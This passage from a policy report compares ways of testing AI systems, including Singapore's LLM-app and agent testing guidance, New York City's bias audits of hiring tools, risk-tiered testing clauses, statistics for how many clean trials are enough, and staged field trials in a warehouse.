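Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about parental leave, and the expected answer contains five facts. The chatbot makes four claims, and three are correct. Its precision is 75% (three of four claims) and its completeness is 60% (three of five facts). Precision may matter more here, because the nurse can ask a follow-up question. In a summary of a patient's allergies, completeness may matter more, because an omission could be fatal.

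IMDA also recommends testing components, such as the search step that finds the relevant policy. As at Changi General, the answer can be correct even when an earlier step is faulty.

#### Setting the pass mark

Like the Australian standard, the kit has organisations set their thresholds before testing. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. For other content, an organisation can compare the application with the people who did the job before, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version.

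The kit's example of a numerical threshold comes from Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an agency's chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses on the full set and still pass. But the agency would have to investigate even one failure on the most serious subjects, so what it counts as serious matters more than the 95% pass mark.

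Organisations may also lower a threshold after testing, for instance if they have added a downstream safeguard. It would be better to retest the application with the safeguard in place, to see whether the safeguard works.

The AI Verify Foundation's free software, Moonshot, can run some of these tests. In the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user chooses the number of prompts, another model judges the responses, and the application receives a grade from A to E. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 1,000, so a customer who sees the grade should ask how many prompts were used and which model judged the responses.

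### Testing agents

Checking the final output is even less adequate for AI agents, because they can take actions as well as write answers. IMDA launched a separate framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May and June. This framework is also voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

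IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing four things: whether the agent completes the task, whether it follows policy and asks for approval when it should, whether it uses the right tools correctly, and how it handles errors. It also suggests examining every step, repeating the tests, and testing agents both alone and together. Examining every step makes sense because small error rates compound. If an agent has to get ten steps right and has a 99% chance of success on each, independently of the others, it completes the whole sequence correctly only about 90% of the time.

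In a trial by Google and Singaporean agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it put irrelevant personal details into the application. The details could all have been true, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. The testers recorded the agent's reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given.

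The property company City Developments Limited worried instead that its internal agent would reveal information to the wrong staff. Testers used seven user accounts across four business areas to ask the agent indirect questions about areas that the account in use was not allowed to see. They then compared the answers with those from authorised accounts, which helps to tell a real leak from an invented figure. A hospital could do the same by logging in as one ward's manager and asking about sick leave on another ward.

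IMDA sets no pass marks for agents and recommends a gradual roll-out, because some failures appear only in use. Singapore's Government Technology Agency gave coding agents to its own developers first, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, then began extending them to other agencies.

After deployment, IMDA suggests matching the review of each change to its risk, with a full review for a new model and a lighter one for small changes to the agent's instructions. The lighter reviews need some care, since IMDA also warns that small changes can have larger effects as a system grows more complex. Where a script can mark the results, as at Changi General, an organisation could rerun its old test cases after every change.

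## New York City: one fixed bias audit for hiring tools

Guidance from Singapore, Australia and NIST lets each organisation choose its own tests, but New York City's Local Law 144 specifies the test. An employer can't use certain hiring software until an independent auditor has calculated how people of each sex and race fare under it and the employer has published the results.

The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that this made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to a scheduling tool that assigns nurses exhausting shifts.

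### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

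Suppose two hospitals buy the same software to score nurses' applications. The first interviews whoever scores highest. The second gives the score 30% of the weight, references 35% and qualifications 35%. Only the first hospital needs an audit, although a low score could still keep an applicant from getting the job at the second. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could be scored by the same tool at both and have the protection of an audit at only one.

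The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to an office there, and employment agencies based in the city. Software that searches a database for people to invite to apply is exempt because those people haven't applied yet. A biased search tool could therefore exclude people without the audit counting them.

### What the auditor calculates

The main figure is the impact ratio:

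$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The second group's impact ratio is $0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6$, and the first group's is 1.

The auditor does this for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit has 23 ratios. If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

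The figures normally come from the tool's actual use. Employers can pool their records, but an employer that relies on the pooled audit must contribute its own unless it has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate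 violation.

The law answers the six practical questions more firmly than the voluntary frameworks do, with two exceptions:

| Question | Answer in Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | An auditor with no role in the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor |
| What do they test? | Selections or scores, by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Against which acceptance criterion? | None |
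| How much testing is enough? | Open, because the auditor judges whether there are enough records |
| When do they repeat it? | At least once a year |
| Who checks the result? | DCWP, mostly after complaints, and anyone who reads the summary |

### No pass mark, and the four-fifths guideline

An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. According to DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no particular action in response to the results. DCWP's worked example of a scoring tool, which rates applicants for "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency enforces the main local one.

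The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency for workplace discrimination, does use a threshold. Under the four-fifths guideline, it has generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the example above, the tool would have had to select at least 40 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guideline is only a rule of thumb. A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Disparate-impact cases concern unequal results, regardless of intent, and Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes three steps in such a case. First, the applicant must show a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still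 win by identifying an equally effective method with less disparity. New York's audit provides numbers only for the first step.

The guideline may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the federal government, concluded that the EEOC guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC then sent a plan to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the withdrawal is planned to take effect in January 2027.

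Employers would still have reason to pay attention to low ratios. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, though the federal government may be less willing to pursue it. New York's formula would stay the same because it is in the city's own rule. But readers of an audit would lose the usual standard for judging a ratio, and the city has never set one of its own.

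### How many employers published an audit

In the first months of enforcement, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that theirs was exempt, emailed their notices to candidates, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. An employer could also have completed an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to, a problem they call "null compliance".

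Employers could even save money by keeping a bad result private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. If employers with bad results tend to hide them, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

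The 53% is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study's 96% is the share of individual ratios above 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. The two samples also differ, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

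The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. This undermines an explanation the agency had given a few months earlier, when its commissioner told the city council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A low count is poor evidence of how many employers were complying, because most calls didn't get through and applicants can't complain about tools they don't know exist.

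Mayuga gave a better explanation in the same testimony, saying that DCWP is not an expert in AI or discrimination and received no new resources for this law. Checking a published audit against a list takes little expertise, but finding out whether an employer wrongly treated its tool as exempt takes much more.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use the score.

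#### What has changed since

Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over DCWP in 2026 under a new mayor. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, also tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

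It is too early to tell whether enforcement of this law has improved. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, and there has been no sign of one since. The audit has not changed, but City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

Local Law 144 takes its sex and race categories from a workforce report that US employers have had to file since the 1960s. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that requirement, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Since the law refers to categories "required to be reported", an employer could argue that there are none left to audit. A court might well reject that argument, but the city council could remove the doubt by writing the categories into the law.

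### What the audit misses

The audit does not test whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose nurses at random would get ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, but would be useless for hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results measured that function and not the hiring tool. A low ratio can also mislead if the tool checks for a qualification that the job requires and that fewer people in one group have.

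The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability, age or pregnancy. A tool that marks down anyone with a two-year gap in their work history could reject many people who had been seriously ill while all 23 ratios stayed near 1. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to cover more groups. Covering disability would mean asking applicants about something many prefer not to disclose.

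**Small groups.** In DCWP's worked example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and a ratio that changes this much with one applicant is weak evidence for or against bias. The rule also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. The employer would still have to publish their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio, but the table itself would no longer show any ratio below 0.8.

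Auditors can't guess the sex or race of applicants who don't state it, so they leave those applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

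Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 83% of which had some missing data. Where they could calculate the range, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants instead resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%, which still makes a reported 0.9 hard to rely on.

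For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If a hospital has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median, the official impact ratio is 1. If the hospital interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from the first group and 4 from the second, the ratio of interview rates is $0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25$.

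Pooling employers' data hides this further, since employers that share an audit may use different cut-offs and hire for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted on its website. Some employers' audits of the same vendor's tools had many identical results.

### The case for a fixed test

These gaps are visible because the law made employers publish specific figures, which is one argument for a fixed audit over letting employers design their own tests. Singapore's assurance pilot probably produced better tests, since each one fitted its application, but the results stayed confidential.

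A fixed list of contents also makes a published audit easy to check. Because the Comptroller's staff and DCWP were looking for the same items, the staff could find problems that DCWP had missed. Two reviewers examining a company's tests under Australia's guardrail 4 would first need access to a registry that the company doesn't have to publish, and would then have to agree on whether the company's criteria were strict enough.

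The other advantage is that audits can be compared. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits by 11 auditors into one dataset because they all measured the same things. A fixed calculation is also easy to repeat. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. They also recommend changes to the metrics and data requirements, so they do not treat those tests as sufficient.

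The audits are harder to compare in practice than the formula suggests. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently, for instance when deciding which groups to include. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

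Several of these faults could be fixed while keeping the test the same for everyone. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository, a standard format, a ban on overwriting old audits, and a requirement that employers register an audit before using a tool. Job seekers would benefit too, because at present they "can’t be expected to find or make use of" the documents, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

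A register would not catch employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To find them, the city would need to require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the score. DCWP could then ask an employer to demonstrate this if its statement looked doubtful.

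## How a testing requirement can be made to depend on context

New York's audit is the most rigid of the five approaches. It still leaves two of the six practical questions open, and the other four approaches each leave more.

| Question | Australia's national guidance | Australian workplace safety | NIST framework | Singapore's Starter Kit | New York's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developer or deployer | Employer; designers and suppliers of "plant" | Open | The organisation with the application | An independent auditor |
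| What do they test? | Model and system in 2024; mostly open since 2025 | The control measures | The system, in conditions "similar" to deployment | The application and its components | Selections or scores, by sex and race |
| Against which acceptance criterion? | The organisation's own | Risk minimised so far as is reasonably practicable | The organisation's own risk tolerance | The organisation's own, with no failures advised for some content | None |
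| How much testing is enough? | Open | Open, but more for greater dangers | Open | 30 to 200 prompts suggested, by breadth of topic | Open |
| When do they repeat it? | Monitoring, plus audits if the risk warrants them | Regularly, and on five triggers | Regularly, at intervals the organisation picks | Mostly open; for agents, after changes | Every year |
| Who checks the result? | The accountable person, plus a reviewer for some uses | Open, but safety representatives can demand a review | Mostly open | Open | The city, and anyone who reads the summary |

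The row on the amount of testing is the emptiest. Only Singapore suggests numbers, and they vary with how wide the topic is but not with how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A drafter can fill that row and tighten the others without requiring everyone to run the same test.

### One model in two workplaces

A logistics company might use the same language model in two places. In the head office, the model drafts about 50 notices a week to staff, on subjects such as building closures and parking, and a personnel officer checks each one before sending it. In the warehouse, the model assigns jobs based on the orders and each worker's location, certificates and past pace. It sends 2,000 jobs a day to workers' handsets, and nobody reviews a job before the worker starts it.

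"Test before deployment" applies equally to both. A model test would also give both the same result, because the model is the same.

### Risk tiers that fix the amount of testing

A tiered clause sorts uses by risk, then sets how much testing each tier requires and what kind of tester does it. Australia's guidance sorts uses with twelve yes/no questions, but the answers have very little effect on the testing it calls for. A stricter version could read: "If nobody reviews an output before it affects a person's safety, the organisation tests at least 2,995 cases, and someone outside the team that built or bought the system runs the test."

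For the logistics company, the tiers might work like this:

| | Office notices | Warehouse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the output takes effect | Yes | No |
| Worst likely harm | Staff turn up at a closed building | A worker is badly hurt |
| Outputs per day | 10 | 2,000 |
| Amount of testing | 59 drafts, and a check on the reviewer | 2,995 allocations, and a field trial |
| Tester | The personnel team | People outside the project |

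The European Union's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, also uses tiers. Certain uses in employment fall into its "high-risk" tier, which requires testing. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples that resemble both of the company's uses. A scheduler that ranks logistics workers by punctuality, ratings and refused shifts is high-risk. A writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have finished them is exempt, because it has no influence on the decision. By that reasoning, the warehouse tool is high-risk because it uses each worker's past pace, but the parking notices are not.

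The European line does not fit physical safety well. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the high-risk category as including AI that allocates tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits. A tool that used only location and stock levels might fall outside it, although it could just as easily send someone under a moving load. A drafter who cares about injuries should also sort systems by the injuries they could cause. The European tier determines only whether the testing article applies, not how many trials are required, so a program that ranks CVs and one that runs a warehouse are subject to the same wording.

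Once a tier imposes a burden, companies will look for the easiest way into a lower one, most obviously by adding a reviewer. But if the warehouse ran around the clock and a supervisor had to approve every allocation, she would have 43 seconds for each and no time for anything else. Even careful review can work less well than expected. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

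A tiered clause should therefore give credit for human review only after someone has tested the reviewer. In the office, a colleague could slip 59 faulty notices in among the ordinary ones over a few months. If the personnel officer catches all 59, she probably misses fewer than 1 in 20. Suppose the model gets 1 notice in 20 wrong and she misses 1 in 20 of those. Then 1 notice in 400 goes out wrong, or about one every eight weeks. If she catches only half, the staff get more than one wrong notice a week from the same model. (Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly.)

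Small firms can fairly object that a fixed amount of testing costs them more per employee. Tiers remove most of the burden from low-risk uses, because a café that uses AI to draft staff notices could check 59 of them in a couple of afternoons. They don't reduce testing for a warehouse with eight workers, and it is hard to see why they should, since a falling pallet does the same damage there as in a larger one. But the supplier could run the 2,995 trials once and share the results, so that each small warehouse doesn't have to repeat them, provided the clause says how closely the supplier's test must match the customer's site.

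### How many clean trials are enough

The amounts in those tiers come from the same calculation that gave 299 clean outputs for an error rate of 1 in 100. Solved for the failure rate $p$, it gives the 95% upper limit after $n$ independent trials without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. Applied to the warehouse, the formula gives:

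| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the tool may make far fewer errors. But a company that stops after 299 trials without an error has no good evidence that the tool makes fewer than 20 bad allocations a day.

Whether even two failures a day are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Sending a worker to the wrong aisle twice a day is a nuisance, but sending someone without a forklift certificate to drive a forklift that often is not tolerable. More trials are a poor remedy, because to rule out a rate of one such failure a year, the company would need about 2.2 million trials without one. It would do better to have ordinary software check for the certificate and refuse the job if it is missing, then test that software. A good clause allows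 this, so that companies don't pay for trials that a simple block makes unnecessary.

A rule that accepts only runs with no failures can also reject good tools. A tool that fails 1 time in 1,000 has one-tenth the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 100, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. But if the clause lets the company repeat the test on fresh cases until it gets a run with no failures, a tool that fails 1 time in 100 has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The clause should fix the number of attempts in advance, or allow a set number of failures in a longer test, and should require the company to report every attempt.

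#### Five shifts, five tests

The warehouse has five kinds of shift: weekday mornings, afternoons and nights, and weekend days and nights. If the testers spread 299 trials evenly over them, each gets about 60. Sixty trials without a failure on weekend nights rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 20 or higher for those nights, which is far weaker than the 1 in 100 for all 299 trials together. Ruling out 1 in 100 for every kind of shift takes 299 trials for each, or 1,495 in total.

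The same applies to any group that might fare worse, such as new workers or those who read the handset in a second language. Nobody can test every combination, so the drafter or the company has to choose the groups for which a difference is plausible and would be serious.

#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes independent trials, but allocations from the same night share the same stock file, staff and software version. A tool that makes 2,000 allocations a day may therefore not provide 2,995 independent trials in a day and a half. Suppose an out-of-date stock file would spoil a whole night's allocations. Ten clean nights would then count as only ten trials, even though they contain thousands of allocations, and the fault could still affect up to 26% of nights.

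Unrepresentative trials are a worse problem than too few trials, because collecting more of them doesn't help. A million replayed allocations from July provide little evidence about performance in December, when the warehouse has twice the orders and many temporary workers.

Repeating one case many times can't replace testing many cases, but running each case only once can also miss a fault. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who had tried only the first message would have recorded a success. For the most serious hazards, testers should therefore word each case in several ways, run it several times, and count it as failed if any run fails.

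### Acceptance criteria from a hazard list

Specifying a number of trials is useful only if the tester knows what counts as a failure. Australia's 2024 standard derives its acceptance criteria from a list of harms, and the EU AI Act makes a similar method binding. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose".

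"Prior defined" means that a developer cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the score. "Probabilistic" allows for a failure rate, since no realistic test can show that a language model never fails. The requirement depends on context through the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the article does not specify what is appropriate for a warehouse.

The same article requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. Dangerous lifting jobs would therefore be unacceptable even if the tool almost never sent anyone to the wrong aisle. Developers must also consider the knowledge and training they can expect users to have. But the article covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the warehouse is dangerous because the employer has cut the night shift to three people, the employer is probably responsible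 for that risk.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including those in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026.

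For the logistics company, the hazard list and criteria could look like this, with invented pass marks:

| Hazard | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| A notice gives the wrong date or place | The personnel officer catches all 59 planted errors |
| A notice reveals why someone is on leave | No such detail appears in 299 drafts made from files that contain it |
| A worker gets a forklift job without a certificate | The software block refuses every such job in the test set |
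| Heavy lifts come too close together | No worker on any replayed shift gets more than 12 heavy lifts in an hour |
| The overall pace exhausts people | No test of single allocations can settle this, so it needs a field trial |

Separate criteria, like those for the factory's hazard alarms, keep the most dangerous errors from being hidden in a single score. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that benchmarks don't measure variation or catastrophic errors, which may help explain why models with good scores disappoint in industry.

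#### When companies choose criteria that suit them

A company that writes its own criteria can write easy ones, or leave an awkward hazard off the list. Setting the criteria in advance doesn't prevent this, since a company usually knows roughly what its tool can do.

Several additions would make the clause stricter. A regulator could publish a short list of hazards for each kind of use, which companies could add to but not cut. For the worst hazards, it could set the pass mark itself, as Singapore's kit does when it recommends no failures on content about self-harm. The clause could also require companies to compare the system with whatever did the job before. If the warehouse supervisors used to give workers at most eight heavy lifts an hour, the company would have to explain a limit of 12.

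People who know the hazard can also improve the measure. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell described working with experts in gendered hate speech to measure misogyny more precisely than generic "toxicity" benchmarks do. In a warehouse, the equivalent experts are the people who do the lifting. They have their own interest in the result and might ask for a stricter limit than safety requires, so the company should record their proposal next to its own and explain any difference.

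### Operating conditions outside which results do not count

Meeting even a demanding criterion proves little if the test conditions were unlike the conditions of use. A clause can address this: "A test result counts only for the conditions in which the test took place, and use in any other conditions counts as untested." The company then has to state the test conditions.

The conditions for the notices might be that they are one-page announcements in English, drafted in a particular chat product and checked by a trained officer who reviews no more than 20 a day. The conditions for the warehouse might be the current floor plan, no more than 60 workers, and a named version of the model connected to the company's own software. A test of the notices then would not count for the warehouse, and nobody could cite the model's good record in the office as a reason to skip the warehouse test.

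#### The same model through another door

Seemingly minor technical conditions can affect test results. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API, which lets other software use a model directly, and the ordinary chat product. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

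The chat products were also less consistent. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat products and 96.9% of the time through the API.

The gap averaged 3.4 points but was uneven. On one test of commonsense language understanding, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat product than through the API. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by about five points through the API but narrowly lost to it in the chat product. Across all nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order. A company that used API scores to choose a chat model for its office could easily have picked the wrong one.

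Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API by adding the instructions these products are believed to give their models. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat products' but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. They could not confirm that the API and the chat products always used exactly the same version of a model, so different versions may explain part of the gap. Buyers can't see the version either, so this uncertainty matters much less to them than it does for explaining the gap.

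#### What published benchmarks can contribute

Companies will want to rely on published benchmark scores because the scores are free. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also explains how convenient questions can mislead. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better.

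A benchmark can still be informative if its conditions are known. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card on which the benchmark's designers state who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether there is any back-and-forth, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. Someone who wants to use the score then notes which of these assumptions hold in their own setting. In the paper's sample card, which checks a medical benchmark's assumptions against a chatbot for patients, four of the five assumptions fail and the other holds only partly.

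The card would show the logistics company that a benchmark treating the model's answer as final fits the warehouse better than the office in this respect, because nobody in the warehouse reviews the answer. The benchmark would probably fit the warehouse badly in all other respects, unless its designers had based the questions on warehouse work.

#### General-purpose models

A common objection to context-dependent testing is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The Australian Government's guidance accepts that it is "impossible to evaluate all possible use cases". This is a good argument against making the model's developer test every use, but it is weaker against making the warehouse test one use, because the warehouse chose that use and knows what it is.

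Stated conditions divide the testing between the developer and the deployers. The developer tests general abilities and dangers and says what it tested. Each deployer tests its own use, and must test again if that use moves outside the stated conditions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources already asks organisations to document the intended uses and expected contexts of each system, and warns that AI systems can drift beyond them without any explicit change or notice. A record of what people ask the notice tool to do would show the office when this has happened, for example if managers have begun using it to draft dismissal letters.

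Suppliers may try to avoid the requirement by stating very narrow conditions. A supplier could say that it tested its allocation tool only on weekday mornings with experienced staff, but advertise it for every warehouse in the country. The EU AI Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, helps here because it includes the conditions of use that a developer specifies in promotional and sales materials as well as in its instructions. A supplier that advertises its tool for night-time use would struggle to argue that such use was outside the tool's intended purpose.

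### Field trials in stages

Some harms don't appear in any single output. Suppose the warehouse workers used to pick 80 items an hour and the new tool raises this to 100. Every allocation could be correct, legal and within the limit on heavy lifts, and the workers could still end the week exhausted. Safety researchers and unions call this work intensification. A tester who checked 2,995 allocations would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the total and from how people respond to it, such as by skipping breaks to keep up or carrying two boxes at a time.

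Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist at the University of Adelaide, said in comments Scimex collected in 2024 that some risks cannot be predicted from a model's performance alone and need to be assessed as people work with it.

#### How much a better benchmark could have caught

It would be cheaper to improve the laboratory test until it predicts such problems. Raman and colleagues tried to work out how far that could go, using the data from the medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which models did well alone and badly with members of the public. They changed the test one step at a time:

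| Test | Correct conditions |
|---|---|
| Doctors' descriptions, single message | 95% |
| Patients' own descriptions, single message | 83% |
| Patients' own descriptions, full conversation | 64% |
| What the users themselves concluded | 34% |

More realistic questions and conversations account for 31 points of the drop, and a benchmark could include both. The last 30 points depend on what people did with the answers. A benchmark made of conversations doesn't record that, so measuring this part of the drop required real users.

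The numbers come from one reanalysis of one study, which used models from 2024, and Raman and colleagues warn that they may not hold in other settings. The share assigned to each step also depends on the order of the steps. The division itself is convincing, though, and it applies directly to the logistics company. The company could use realistic test cases to check whether the allocations make sense, but it would still have to watch people carry them out.

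Simulated users are no substitute for this. The simulated users that Bean and colleagues tried did better than the real participants and varied less, and a simulated picker would presumably not get tired.

#### Four stages for the warehouse

A clause can require the trial to begin where mistakes do no harm and to widen only when each stage has met its criteria:

1. The tool allocates last month's orders on a computer, and testers look for unsafe jobs.
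2. It runs live for two weeks, but supervisors continue to allocate the work and compare their choices with the tool's.
3. It allocates work on weekday mornings for six weeks, with a supervisor who can overrule it.
4. It extends to the other four shifts one at a time, with nights last.

The third stage needs a comparison, because orders and staffing change from week to week. The company could have the tool and the supervisors allocate in alternate weeks. The stage also needs a rule for stopping early, which the company should write before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool.

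The notices don't need any of this. A month of normal use with a few planted errors would be enough of a field trial, and if it went badly, the office could go back to writing the notices itself.

A short trial may include too few injuries to show whether the tool makes them more likely. In a warehouse with five injuries a year, about half an injury would be expected in six weeks. Even if the tool doubled the injury rate, there would be roughly a one in three chance of seeing none. The company therefore has to measure things that happen more often, such as missed breaks, the pace in the last hour of a shift, and how often workers report pain.

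Such stand-ins can mislead. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers liked the notes they had written with a language model's help, but were no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. A survey showing that warehouse workers are satisfied would be similarly weak evidence, because people may enjoy a faster pace for six weeks and hurt their backs in the sixth month. Some measurements should therefore continue after the trial ends.

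#### Permission, length and cost

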